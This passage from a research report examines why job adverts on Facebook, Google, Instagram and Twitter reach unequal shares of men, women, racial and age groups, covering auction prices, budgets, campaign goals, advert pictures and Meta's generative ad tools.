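Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the test in the United States on three other services. On Google's network of partner websites, which required targeting criteria, they used keywords such as "science jobs" and "engineering careers" and bid 50 cents a click. On Instagram, they let the system set the bids. On Twitter, they promoted a plain-text message and bid up to $1 for each click, retweet or like. They left out LinkedIn because it did not report results by gender.

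The costs per 1,000 impressions below follow from the prices and click-through rates they report, or, for Twitter, from total spending.

| | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Women's share | Click-through rate, men / women | Cost per 1,000 impressions, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 191 countries | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 44% | 0.131% / 0.167% | $0.16 / $0.20 |
| Google | 38,000 | 26,817 | 41% | 0.97% / 1.71% | $1.84 / $3.42 |
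| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 14% | 0.59% / 0.27% | $5.61 / $4.70 |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | 44% | not reported | $0.71 / $0.59 |

Men received more impressions on every platform, which supports the view that the pattern is not peculiar to Facebook. The prices are less consistent. On Google, as on Facebook, women clicked more often and each click cost about the same for both genders, so impressions to women were much more expensive. On Twitter and Instagram, impressions to women were cheaper. Lost auctions could still explain why women received fewer impressions there, since the bills again cover only the impressions that the advertiser won. But this explanation fits both higher and lower prices for women, so neither result supports it much.

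Instagram's results are the hardest to reconcile with the argument that clicks don't matter. It was the only service on which men clicked at a higher rate than women, and it had by far the largest imbalance in who was shown the advert. Each click from a woman cost $1.74, against $0.95 for a man. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that the difference in click-through rates may have made the imbalance worse. But the women's rate is a rough estimate based on only about four clicks. Instagram's system may have predicted correctly that women were less interested, or it may have made that prediction too early, from very few responses.

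In reply to the research, Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice president for adverts, told Scientific American that a campaign may reach more men or more women because of both how people respond and the demand from other advertisers.

### Newer evidence on prices

Mehrjoo, Cuevas and Cuevas (2024), in *Online advertisement in a pink-colored market*, measured the price difference on a much larger scale. Facebook estimates for advertisers how many impressions or clicks a given budget will buy, based on recent auctions. Between November 2022 and January 2023, the researchers collected these estimates for men and women in 227 countries and territories, divided into audiences by 10,000 interests. At the median, 1,000 impressions cost 19% more for women than for men, while a click cost about 1% more.

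Women click on a typical Facebook advert nearly a fifth more often than men do, so they cost more to reach. A job advert competes equally for women only if they are also about a fifth more likely than men to click on it. If men and women are equally likely to click, the employer is underbidding for women. Women can therefore be shown the advert less often because rivals' adverts appeal to them, even if they are as interested in the job as men are. For audiences with career-related interests, the median premium for women was 14%.

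The premium was 31% in the most developed countries, as measured by the United Nations' index of health, education and income, and 5% in the least developed. This is a problem for Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation. If prices drove the gap in their test, it should have been wider in rich countries, but they found no significant difference between countries above and below the median income. The website had raised its bids in some of the richest countries, which may have narrowed the gap there, and the premium may have followed a different pattern across countries in 2016. Still, the lack of a relationship with income weakens the case that prices account for most of the worldwide gap.

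Mehrjoo and colleagues used Facebook's estimates, but Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets*, used the prices Facebook charged. For one week in July 2017, they bought adverts with the charity GiveDirectly, spending $20 a day on each of 14 combinations of age and gender in the United States. They also used prices from 32 sets of adverts that other researchers had bought in September 2018. Prices were not consistently higher for women or for men in either campaign.

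The two studies may disagree partly because they cover different budgets. At the smallest budget Facebook gave estimates for, Mehrjoo and colleagues found a median premium of only 2%, rising to about 20% at larger ones, though they warn that the estimates for small budgets are erratic. A small advertiser buys the cheapest impressions available, and those may cost much the same for both genders. Gentzkow and colleagues' data also cover far fewer adverts. But they are prices actually paid for showing the same advert to each group, in a country where Facebook's estimates imply a large premium, so they give employers reason to doubt that women always cost more to reach.

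Corpus and Koenecke provide more recent prices from Google Search, where they studied the state agency's adverts for business support. In 2024, a campaign that asked Google to maximise clicks delivered 55% of its impressions to men. Men also clicked on it more often than women did, so price and predicted interest could both have skewed delivery towards men. In early 2025, the researchers ran separate campaigns for men and women and spent almost exactly the same amount on each. Men still received 52% of the impressions, so an impression shown to a woman cost about 10% more than one shown to a man.

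The 2019 paper on bidding strategies predicted this outcome, because if an advertiser runs separate campaigns for men and women with equal budgets, they reach equal numbers only if men and women cost the same to reach. The ban on targeting job adverts by gender usually rules out separate campaigns anyway, and Facebook rejected Lambrecht and Tucker's attempt to run them.

Prices don't fully explain unequal delivery, since Ali and colleagues' cashier adverts reached mostly women. A French school's advert was also shown unequally to girls and boys, even though they cost the same to reach.

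### Age and race

Gentzkow and colleagues did find price differences between age groups. On Facebook, the oldest users cost about 3.4 times as much per impression as the youngest in 2017, and about 1.8 times as much in 2018. If those prices still hold, crowding out would push a job advert open to all ages towards younger people, whatever its effect on the balance between men and women.

Gentzkow and colleagues attribute this to how much time people spend with a medium rather than how much money they spend. Younger people use several social networks, so an advertiser that misses them on one can reach them on another, and no single network can charge much for them. Older people use fewer networks and are harder to find elsewhere. On television the reverse is true, because younger people watch less of it. Ali Yurukoglu, one of the researchers, told SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy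 institute, that "it's a supply story" and not purely one of demand. This explanation challenges Lambrecht and Tucker's emphasis on women's purchasing power, but it is compatible with crowding out, because an employer that bids the same amount for everyone will reach fewer members of an expensive group, whatever makes that group expensive.

Evidence on the price of reaching different racial groups is scarcer. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* estimated the cost per person reached by race and gender, but it did so to measure how much Meta's VRS adds to an advertiser's costs. It used a hair-product advert that the researchers expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women. The costs therefore depend on the platform's predictions about that product as well as on rivals' bids, so they cannot show whether an employer would pay more to reach Black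 people than white people.

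## How do the budget, the bid and the campaign goal change who sees an advert?

If women cost more to reach than men, an employer should be able to reach more women by spending more. Ali and colleagues tested this on Facebook by running the same advert, with the same targeting, at daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Only the budget could then explain a consistent difference between the audiences. They ran several copies at each budget because a small budget reaches few people. At $10 per 1,000 viewers, $1 reaches about 100 people, and chance alone can change the share of men in an audience that small by up to ten percentage points.

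The audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budgets and less than 45% men at the highest. Ali and colleagues ran the test twice, once with the advert open to everyone in the United States and once with lists of random phone numbers that Facebook had matched to accounts. The correlation between the budget and the men's share was -0.88 for the whole country and -0.73 for the phone lists. A correlation of -1 would mean that the share fell in a perfectly straight line as the budget rose. Differences in budget were associated with about 77% of the variation between runs for the whole country and 53% for the phone lists. Ali and colleagues suggest that the effect was stronger for the whole country because Facebook had more people to choose from.

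### From budget to bid

When Facebook bids on an employer's behalf, a larger budget for the same period lets it bid higher and win more expensive auctions. In the toy auction from the previous section, where the rival bids 1 to 3 for men and 2 to 4 for women, the employer's audience changes with its bid as follows:

| Employer's bid | Men reached | Women reached | Men's share | Total cost | Cost per viewer |
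|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 200 | 100 | 67% | 500 | 1.67 |
| 3.5 | 300 | 200 | 60% | 1,100 | 2.20 |
| 4.5 | 300 | 300 | 50% | 1,500 | 2.50 |

The employer reaches an even audience only when it outbids the rival for everyone. This is expensive because reaching each of the last 100 women costs 4, compared with 1 for each of the first 100 men.

In this auction, the budget affects the audience's gender split only by changing the bid. If the employer keeps its bid at 2.5 but has 250 to spend instead of 500, it reaches about 100 men and 50 women before the money runs out, and the audience is still 67% male.

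In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), a study of political adverts, the same research team measured how quickly real costs rise as an advert reaches more people. For a week, they spent up to $100 a day on each combination of advert and audience. Showing an advert for Bernie Sanders to the first 1,000 liberal users cost about $5, but once 10,000 had seen it, the next 1,000 cost about $15. Among conservative users, the cost rose from about $10 to about $37. The researchers presume that Facebook first shows an advert to the people who are cheapest to reach. If the cheapest people to reach with a job advert are mostly men, a small budget will run out before the advert reaches many women.

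Some advertisers might accept the extra cost. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* finds that an advertiser that must keep its audience roughly balanced by gender sometimes does better by bidding more than showing the advert is worth. Overpaying to show it to a woman now keeps the audience balanced, so the advertiser can go on bidding to show it to men later.

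### Why the men's share fell below half

The toy auction can't produce an audience with fewer men than women, because it has equal numbers of eligible men and women, who are equally likely to respond, and men never cost more to reach. Women's share is highest when the employer reaches everyone, and even then it is only half. Ali and colleagues' audience went from mostly men to mostly women, so something besides the higher price of reaching women must have affected delivery.

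One possible explanation is that more women than men were available. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* estimated that neutral delivery to uploaded lists that were half men and half women would reach 45% men and 55% women. It attributes the difference to how many of the listed people Facebook could match to accounts. Ali and colleagues' phone lists may have had a similar imbalance. In a separate test, their adverts reached only 39% to 43% men on the phone lists, even with pictures meant to appeal to men. The same adverts reached between 44% and 58% men when opened to the whole country, so this explanation fits the phone-list results better than the nationwide ones.

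The campaign goal may also have contributed. Ali and colleagues asked Facebook for clicks, and women click on typical Facebook adverts more often than men do. If the platform's predictions made showing the advert to a woman worth 4.5 in the toy auction and showing it to a man worth 2.5, the employer would reach 300 women and 200 men, so 40% of the audience would be male.

The budget test shows that the amount an advertiser spends can change the proportions of men and women who see its advert, but it doesn't measure the price of reaching either group. A larger budget also buys more clicks, which give Facebook's models more data about who responds, so some of the change could come from better predictions. Mehrjoo and colleagues estimated that the extra cost of reaching women grew with the budget, which should instead make the audience more male. These later estimates are less certain and don't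 refute the test, but they suggest that doubling a budget won't necessarily raise the share of women who see the advert.

### Asking for views, clicks or applications

The platform's predictions about individuals matter less when an employer asks for views than when it asks for clicks. When the employer asks for applications, the platform has to predict both whether a person will click and whether they will then apply.

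Predicting applications as well as clicks can widen or close the gap between two people's value to an employer. The platform predicted click rates of 2% for Daniel and 1% for Maria, the two jobseekers from the first section. If it expects each of them to apply after one click in ten, their application rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, and Daniel is still worth twice as much to the employer. If it expects Maria to apply after only one click in twenty, he is worth four times as much. But if it expects her to apply after one click in five, perhaps because she clicks only on jobs she really wants, they are worth the same.

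Applications are also rare. An advert that reaches 2,000 people with an application rate of 0.1% produces about two applications. A small employer's own results therefore give the platform little data about who applies, so the platform's predictions probably depend mostly on how people responded to other adverts.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared campaign objectives by advertising real vacancies on Facebook. For each of three occupations (delivery driver, software engineer and sales associate), they advertised similar jobs at two companies with different shares of women on their staff, and ran the pair three times with different audiences. With the conversion objective, which asks Facebook for people likely to take an action such as applying, the two adverts in a pair reached significantly different shares of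 women in all nine runs. With the reach objective, which asks Facebook to show the advert to as many people as possible, the difference was smaller for all three occupations and significant in seven of the nine runs.

Choosing reach therefore seems to reduce the skew without removing it. Imana and colleagues ran the two adverts in each pair at the same time but ran the different objectives one after the other, so the comparison between objectives is less tightly controlled than the comparison within each pair. Changes in the market between runs could have affected the size of the gaps, but they are unlikely to explain why gaps remained under the reach objective, since both adverts in a pair faced the same competitors.

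Choosing reach as the campaign goal may not stop Facebook from considering an advert's content. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* tested this with three identical-looking adverts that showed an American flag and asked people to register to vote. When Facebook's systems checked the page behind each link, the researchers' server gave them a copy of Donald Trump's campaign site, Bernie Sanders's site or a neutral voting page. Everyone who clicked went to the same neutral page, so users could not have responded differently to the three adverts, yet Facebook still delivered them along political lines. In a conservative audience, the advert linked to Sanders's site cost 1.5 times as much as the one linked to Trump's to reach the same number of people. The test concerned politics, not gender.

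Corpus and Koenecke found that the campaign objective on Google could reverse which gender saw more of a campaign. The state agency's clicks campaign delivered 55% of its impressions to men. The agency ran a second campaign with the same keywords, text and average daily budget, but set it to get the most conversions, which the agency defined as a second click on a useful link on its website. Men received 48.6% of that campaign's impressions.

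The difference matches how people responded, since men clicked more often in the first campaign and women were slightly more likely than men to convert in the second. Corpus and Koenecke offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, because they could not see Google's predictions. In the conversions campaign, men's share also moved above and below half from week to week. Still, the results contradict the idea that asking for a deeper action always favours men. To tell which objective would give it a more even audience, an employer would need to know how often men and women click and apply, and those rates may differ between jobs.

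### Sharing a budget between versions

Automatic budget sharing, described in the first section, can also divide money between several versions of one advert. Meta tracks how people respond to each version and moves money towards those that bring results most cheaply.

Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, tested this tool on Instagram with adverts for wedding photographers, not jobs. They made six sets of four pictures. Each set had the same or a similar photograph with a light-skinned and a dark-skinned model, plus a copy of each, zoomed in so that skin filled more of the picture. They set the campaign goal to engagement, such as likes.

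With budget sharing off, each version received about 25% of the money. With sharing on, Meta spent $159.43 (64%) on the versions showing light-skinned people and $89.70 (36%) on those showing dark-skinned people. The gap was wider within some sets. In a set showing models holding flowers, one version with a light-skinned model received 66% of the money and one with a dark-skinned model received 2.4%.

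The difference in spending was much larger than the difference in likes. When the versions had equal budgets, the light-skinned ones received 1,273 likes and the dark-skinned ones 1,227, a gap of about 4%. When Meta divided the budget, it gave the light-skinned versions 78% more money than the dark-skinned ones.

This appears to happen because Meta gives most of the money to the version with the cheapest likes, even when the differences in cost are small. In five of the six sets, the version that received the most money when the four shared a budget also had the cheapest likes when they had equal budgets. In five of the sets, one version received at least 65% of the shared budget.

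Meta can also abandon a version very early. In the flowers set, the dark-skinned version that received 2.4% of the money reached only 28 people, though nine of them liked it, the highest rate in the set. With equal budgets, likes for this version and the zoomed-in light-skinned version had cost almost the same, about 12 cents each, but when the versions shared a budget, the light-skinned one received seven times as much money.

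This is weaker evidence of a consistent bias against dark-skinned models. The light-skinned versions received most of the money in four sets, the split was about even in a fifth, and a single dark-skinned version received 74% in the sixth. Sehgal and Svirsky report a highly significant overall difference in spending, but their test treats each dollar as if Meta had allocated it independently. Because early results steer later spending, the experiment is closer to six observations than to hundreds. They also describe this part of their study as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

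The tendency to pick one winner would matter for a job advert even without bias in how people respond to skin colour, because different versions can reach different people. In Sehgal and Svirsky's main experiment, where each advert had its own budget, women made up 84% of the audience for the full-size light-skinned pictures and 39% for the zoomed-in ones. If the two versions reached equal numbers of people, the combined audience would be about 62% women, but if the full-size version reached nine times as many, it would be about 80%. Giving each version its own fixed budget would prevent this, though the results would probably cost more.

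### When every advertiser is fair

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that skew can also arise when every advertiser behaves fairly. They count an advertiser as fair if it treats people similarly when they are similar for its purposes. Each advertiser has a measure of the distance between any two people, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they are completely different, and the two people's chances of getting the advert may differ by no more than that distance.

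Suppose an employer and a household goods company compete to show adverts to Maria and Daniel. The two are equally qualified, so their distance for the job is 0, and the employer bids for each of them 50% of the time. Maria buys far more household goods than Daniel, and their distance for those is 0.4. The company bids for her 60% of the time and for him 20% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points, which is within the limit. If both advertisers bid for the same person, the company offers more and wins.

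Daniel sees the job advert when the employer bids and the company doesn't, which happens 50% × 80% = 40% of the time. Maria sees it half as often, 50% × 40% = 20% of the time, although the employer treats them identically and the company has a commercial reason to treat them differently. Dwork and Ilvento accept that it is debatable whether household goods companies should bid more for women, but point out that some products, such as maternity clothes, clearly justify doing so.

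Changing who wins when both advertisers bid can narrow the gap:

| Who wins when both bid | Daniel's chance of seeing the job | Maria's chance of seeing the job |
|---|---|---|
| The household goods company | 40% | 20% |
| Either, by the toss of a coin | 45% | 35% |
| The employer | 50% | 50% |

Giving the employer priority solves the problem here, but it can create the same problem for the other advertiser. An employer may have good reason to bid more often for a trained nurse than for someone without training. If the employer always wins, a nurse and an untrained person who are equally keen on household goods will have different chances of seeing the household goods company's advert. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, whatever rule decides between two competing advertisers, some bidding patterns are fair separately but unfair when combined.

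A job advert can reach fewer women even when advertisers have similar budgets. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) describes a clothing company that targets women and crowds out an employer with a similar bid and budget.

Dwork and Ilvento propose a remedy in which the platform chooses an advertiser at random before considering the viewer. Only that advertiser then decides whether to show its advert. If the platform chose the employer half the time, Maria and Daniel would each have a 25% chance of seeing the job. Both would see it less often than a man does now, and some slots would stay empty. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) cites a proof that, when competition for users is unequal, no auction rule can guarantee this kind of fairness for every type of advert and also serve users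 well overall.

Raising the bid for women can balance an advert's audience by gender while still leaving out some groups of women. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a household goods company that bids very high for new mothers, who are especially valuable customers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for a job advert, 200 of the women are new mothers, and the employer always loses the auctions for them. If it reaches 40% of everyone else, its audience is 400 men and 320 women. It then raises its bid for women until it reaches half of those it can win, so its audience is 400 men and 400 women. The audience is now balanced by gender but still includes no new mothers. The employer would probably never find out, because platforms report an audience's gender but not whether its members have children, and the employer may not be allowed to collect that information itself.

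## How does the picture in an advert change who is shown it?

Two adverts with the same budget, bid, goal and eligible audience can reach very different people because of their pictures. Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert side by side on Facebook, expecting the first to appeal mostly to men and the second mostly to women. They did not target either advert by gender. On average, men made up more than 75% of the bodybuilding audience, and women made up more than 90% of the cosmetics audience.

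### Building an advert up from a link

To find out which part of the adverts affected who saw them, the researchers ran both with only a link and a blank white picture. The audience was 48% men for the advert linking to bodybuilding.com and 40% men for the one linking to the website of the magazine *Elle*, so even the link made a small difference. Adding the headline and text did not change either audience significantly. Adding only the pictures changed the audiences to 91% and 5% men. Combining the pictures with the headline and text had no significant further effect.

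The researchers then swapped the pictures. The cosmetics advert with the bodybuilding picture came closest to an even split between men and women. The bodybuilding advert with the cosmetics picture reached mostly women. The mismatched adverts were less skewed than the originals, so the words and the link had some influence, though less than the picture.

Ali and colleagues chose these two subjects because each is strongly associated with one gender. The results show that a picture can change who is shown an advert, but probably overstate the effect a typical picture would have on a job advert.

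### A picture that nobody could see

Facebook could have shown each advert to a mixed group of users and learned from who clicked. Or its software could have analysed the picture and predicted who would respond before anyone saw the advert.

The timing supports the second explanation. The researchers collected delivery figures every two minutes, and the audiences were lopsided from the start. In another test, they ran the original adverts for 6 hours and 32 minutes and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Click-through rates for men and women did not differ significantly before and after the swap, so a change in users' behaviour is unlikely to have caused the reversal. However, click-through rates measured over a few hours are imprecise, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

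Ali and colleagues also ran a test in which users could not react to what the picture showed. They took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made a copy of each that was more than 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the original picture. Fully transparent copies did not work because Facebook treated them all as the same image and refused the duplicates.

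The researchers also had to optimise the adverts for reach instead of clicks, because Facebook increased the contrast when they chose clicks, which made the hidden pictures visible. They targeted adverts at themselves to check that the reach versions appeared as white squares.

The researchers then ran 25 adverts at once, using the ten visible pictures, their ten nearly transparent copies and five plain white images. The headline, text, link and bidding strategy were the same in every advert. When the adverts were targeted at lists of random phone numbers, men made up 43% of the audience for the pictures aimed at men and 39% for those aimed at women. When the adverts were open to all adult Facebook users in the United States, the shares were 58% and 44%. The transparent copies reached much the same mix of people as the visible originals, and in the phone-list test the plain white images fell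 in between. The difference between the transparent copies aimed at men and those aimed at women was far too large to be chance, with a Z score above 10 in the nationwide test.

Users cannot have caused this difference, since the hidden pictures all looked the same to them. Ali and colleagues conclude that Facebook very probably had software that classified pictures automatically and used the results to steer adverts. They do not know whether the software ignored the transparency and read the original colours, or read the nearly white version, which still contained faint traces of the picture. The test also cannot show whether it recognised objects, recognised people, or only matched patterns in the image to past responses.

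The picture affected delivery even though the researchers had asked for views. This fits the later finding by Imana and colleagues that gaps between job adverts persisted under the reach objective. Because clicks matter less when the goal is reach, the test doesn't show how much users' reactions add to the picture's effect when an employer asks for clicks.

### The person in the picture

Ali and colleagues varied the theme of the picture. Their eleven-job experiment also varied the race and gender of the person pictured, but it was unclear from the results whether that person affected who saw the advert. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues tested this directly in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022). They use "implied" for the gender, race or age that a picture suggests, because nobody can tell a person's actual identity from a photograph.

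They bought 100 stock photographs, five for each combination of two genders, two races (Black and white) and five ages from child to elderly. Each photograph went into the same advert, which linked to a university's guide to careers in project management. To measure the race of the people shown the adverts, they used voter records from Florida and North Carolina and ran every advert twice. One copy went to white voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina, and the other went to Black voters in Florida and white voters in North Carolina. Any preference for one state cancels out across the two copies, which deals with the main weakness of Ali and colleagues' racial figures for jobs. Fewer than 1% of impressions fell outside the two states, compared with about 10% outside the television markets in the earlier study.

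Black people made up 73.8% of the audience for pictures of Black people and 56.3% of the audience for pictures of white people. Women made up 59.4% of the audience for pictures of children and between 48% and 52% for pictures of other age groups. Pictures of older people reached older users. But pictures of women did not reach more women than pictures of men did. Men made up 56.6% of the audience for pictures of teenage girls, and men aged 55 and over saw a disproportionate number of adverts showing younger women.

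Stock photographs also differ in lighting, clothing and pose, and Facebook's system might have been responding to those. Kaplan and colleagues therefore generated faces with StyleGAN 2, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait of a person who doesn't exist. They created 50,000 random faces, had image-recognition software label each one's gender, race and age, and worked out which changes to the network's internal values went with each label. They could then make an invented face look older, or Black instead of white, while keeping the background, clothing and pose almost the same. They made 20 versions of each of five faces.

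Making a face look female also tended to give it a broader smile, so some of the apparent effect of gender may be due to the smile.

The table gives the estimated effect of the person pictured, in percentage points, with the other characteristics held constant. Kaplan and colleagues limited the second and third tests to users aged about 45 or younger because the first had reached mostly older people.

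| Change in the picture | Effect on | Stock photos, all ages | Stock photos, younger users | Generated faces, younger users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black person instead of white | Black share of audience | +18 | +25 | +23 |
| Woman instead of man | Women's share of audience | no significant effect | +8 | +14 |
| Child instead of adult | Women's share of audience | +9 | +13 | +16 |

The effect of race is about the same for generated faces as for photographs, so incidental differences between photographs are unlikely to explain it. Small differences between the columns are unreliable because the tests ran at different times.

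Facebook's system might still have been responding partly to economic status, because the Black voters on the lists tended to live in poorer postal districts than the white voters. When Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the lists so that every group had the same spread of local poverty rates, the effect of picturing a Black person fell to 8.5 points but was still statistically significant. They do not treat the drop as a measure of how much poverty matters, because Facebook rejected many of the adverts and only 24 of the 100 pictures remained in the analysis.

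### The same faces in job adverts

Kaplan and colleagues then advertised the eleven occupations from the 2019 study. For each job, they made four versions of a workplace photograph without people, adding the generated face of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They declared the adverts to Facebook as employment adverts and linked them to listings on Indeed.

Two versions of the lumber advert differed only in the face pictured. The audience was 55% Black when the advert pictured a Black man, and 28% Black and 72% white when it pictured a white man.

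This gap of 27 points is much larger than the average. Across the eleven jobs, picturing a Black person instead of a white one raised the Black share of the audience by 7 points when the person was a man, 14 points when she was a woman and 10.5 points overall. Only about 400 people on average saw each version, so chance alone can produce gaps of several points in a single job. The average across jobs is therefore more reliable than the result for any one job, though the lumber gap is too wide to be plausibly due to chance.

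Picturing a woman instead of a man made no systematic difference to the share of women who saw the job adverts. The estimated effect was 0.2 percentage points, and the kind of job mattered far more. In the stock-photo test open to all ages, a woman's picture also did not reach more women. It did so only in the tests limited to younger users, and Meta does not let employers limit job adverts by age. An employer that pictures a woman may therefore not reach more women, while one that pictures only white people will probably reach fewer Black jobseekers.

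These experiments used simple adverts with a single face on one platform, and included only Black and white voters. They date from 2022, before Meta extended the VRS to job adverts, so gaps like the one in the lumber advert may be narrower now.

### From a picture to a prediction

Software converts the picture into a set of numbers, which a model uses to calculate the estimated action rate for a particular user. The model also uses the platform's data about that user and how similar users responded to similar adverts. It does not need a label for anyone's race. If people with browsing habits like Maria's have mostly ignored adverts with pictures like this one, its estimate for her will be low.

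The picture can also affect the rest of the total value score. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Rao and Korolova, 2023) reports that Facebook uses machine learning for every part of this score, and that its estimate of ad quality is based partly on the image and text. This may be how pictures influenced delivery when Ali and colleagues asked Facebook only for views, but their experiment can't confirm it.

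Early results can reinforce the platform's first guess even when it is wrong. Suppose the warehouse employer from the first section bids $1 per click and needs an estimated action rate above 1.5% to beat its rival. In reality, 1.6% of both men and women would click. The advert pictures a man, and the platform initially estimates 2% for men and 1% for women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 2% | 1% |
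| Does the employer win the auction? | yes | no |
| Click-through rate observed | 1.6% | none, because no women saw the advert |
| Revised estimate | 1.6% | 1% |
| Does the employer win later auctions? | yes | no |

The platform corrects only its estimate for men. If the employer had pictured a woman and the platform's first estimates had been reversed, the audience would have been all women, even though the vacancy, the eligible people and their interest in the job were the same.

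Real delivery is less extreme. Estimates vary within each group, so some women would see the advert. The platform would also learn from their responses and from other adverts with similar pictures. An early audience need not be permanent, as a new picture changed the audience within an hour in the mid-campaign swap.

The model's first guess about who will respond to a picture may also be right. Kaplan and colleagues cite research in which job adverts picturing a more diverse group attracted more interest from minority candidates without putting off others. If Black jobseekers are more likely to click on an advert that pictures a Black worker, a model that guesses this is accurate. An employer that pictures a white worker then loses Black applicants in two ways, because fewer Black people see the advert and those who do are less likely to respond. Rao and Korolova point out that the VRS addresses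 only the first loss, since it evens out impressions but does not change how people react to the picture.

### Pictures and text made by the platform

Advertisers in these experiments chose one picture and Facebook decided who saw it. Platforms can now also alter or create the picture. Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* describes a tool that makes several variations of an advert and shows each user the one they are most likely to respond to. Daniel and Maria could therefore see different pictures for the same vacancy.

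Running versions of an advert with different pictures could in principle make delivery more even. If one version pictures a woman and the platform predicts that Maria has a 2% chance of clicking on it, the employer wins the auction for her as well as for Daniel. But the platform could also settle on a version that appeals mainly to one group. When Meta divided a budget between Sehgal and Svirsky's wedding photographs, it usually gave most of the money to one of them.

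Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* lists features that crop a picture, expand it or alter its brightness. The feature that fits pictures to different parts of Facebook and Instagram is on by default. Even a simple change like cropping may affect who is shown an advert, since Sehgal and Svirsky's zoomed-in pictures of light-skinned models reached a much lower share of women than the full-size ones.

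Other features use generative AI. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, updated in June 2026, explains how to generate new text from an advertiser's existing text, previous adverts or business page. The guide makes advertisers responsible for checking the results before publication. Meta is also introducing a tool that produces versions of an advert for different types of customer, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta adds AI dubbing, persona ads and creator APIs to boost performance*. For headphones, it might make a stylish picture for people interested in fashion and, for frequent travellers, one that emphasises comfort.

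Meta's text tool uses similar "personas". *Tailor Text Variations to Personas*, by the advertising consultant Jon Loomer, quotes Meta's on-screen note that these "are not targeting categories" and that delivery follows the advertiser's audience settings. Those settings determine who is eligible to see an advert, but Ali and colleagues' experiments show that the advert's content can change who actually sees it, even when the settings stay the same.

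AI tools can also change who appears in a picture. Meta's AI suggested adding men to an advert for a women's networking group in Montana, according to a Business Insider investigation cited in The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* reports that Meta ran an AI-made advert featuring a grandmother for several days before True Classic, a clothing brand that usually targets men aged 30 to 45, noticed it. Meta replied that advertisers can review fully generated images before they run, but True Classic says it had no chance to. Marketing Brew (2026) quotes another marketer who has seen "full reimaginations" of adverts, including still pictures turned into videos. In Kaplan and colleagues' stock-photo test, replacing a younger adult with an elderly person raised the share of viewers aged 65 and over by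 about 12 percentage points, so a change like the one to True Classic's advert could alter the audience considerably.

Generated pictures may also follow stereotypes about work. Rao and Korolova cite research in which image generators depicted dental assistants almost exclusively as women and chief executives exclusively as men. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) tested three image generators with short descriptions of what real adverts urge people to do and why, then used face-recognition software to estimate the gender and race of the people in the pictures. The study did not run the pictures as adverts, so it cannot show who would see them.

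It is unclear how many of these tools employers can use. When Meta introduced its generative tools in 2023, it barred them from housing, employment and credit adverts, as Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune. Meta said the restriction applied while it continued to test the tools, according to the South African news site TechCentral. In September 2024, Meta (2024) told developers, less categorically, that employment adverts "may not have immediate access to all generative AI features". Its current rules for job adverts, in *Special Ad Categories* (updated in May 2026), restrict the audience an employer can choose but do not mention generated pictures or text.

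There appears to be no published test of how platform-made pictures or text affect the delivery of job adverts. The question is becoming more pressing because Meta aims, by the end of 2026, to let advertisers supply only a product image and a budget and leave the rest to the platform, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. Researchers could adapt Kaplan and colleagues' design by running adverts for the same vacancies with the platform's picture and text tools switched on and off. The 88 job adverts in the original experiment cost $217.

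## What happens when an employer writes or illustrates an advert for one group?

In 2019 Facebook stopped letting US employers aim job adverts at one gender, but employers still decide whom to picture and how to describe the work. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova argue that an employer could use these choices to get round the ban. A trucking company that wanted only male drivers could picture only men. Women who saw the advert might then feel unwelcome, and Facebook might show it to fewer of them. A company could also choose pictures and wording to recruit more women.

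### Whom employers picture

In January 2023, Nagaraj Rao and Korolova collected adverts for truck drivers and nurses from Meta's public library of adverts. They chose these occupations because about 92% of US truck drivers are men and 88% of nurses are women, and because the library held thousands of adverts for each. The library loads only a few hundred results at a time, so they ran 26 versions of each search, each with a different letter of the alphabet added. They then downloaded every picture from the current job adverts of each advertiser they had found.

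Two people labelled the apparent gender of the workers in each picture, ignoring others, such as a driver's family. After the researchers dropped advertisers whose pictures they could not classify, 159 truck-driver advertisers and 259 nurse advertisers had pictured at least one worker. The pictures showed only male workers for 90 of the truck-driver advertisers (57%) and only female workers for 108 of the nurse advertisers (42%). Very few advertisers went against the stereotype, with 5 truck-driver advertisers picturing only women and 4 nurse advertisers picturing only men.

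| Different pictures used | Truck-driver advertisers showing people | Of these, only men | Nurse advertisers showing people | Of these, only women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 25 (76%) | 64 | 45 (70%) |
| 2–5 | 59 | 42 (71%) | 107 | 48 (45%) |
| 6–9 | 28 | 13 (46%) | 49 | 8 (16%) |
| 10–14 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 15 or more | 29 | 4 (14%) | 19 | 1 (5%) |

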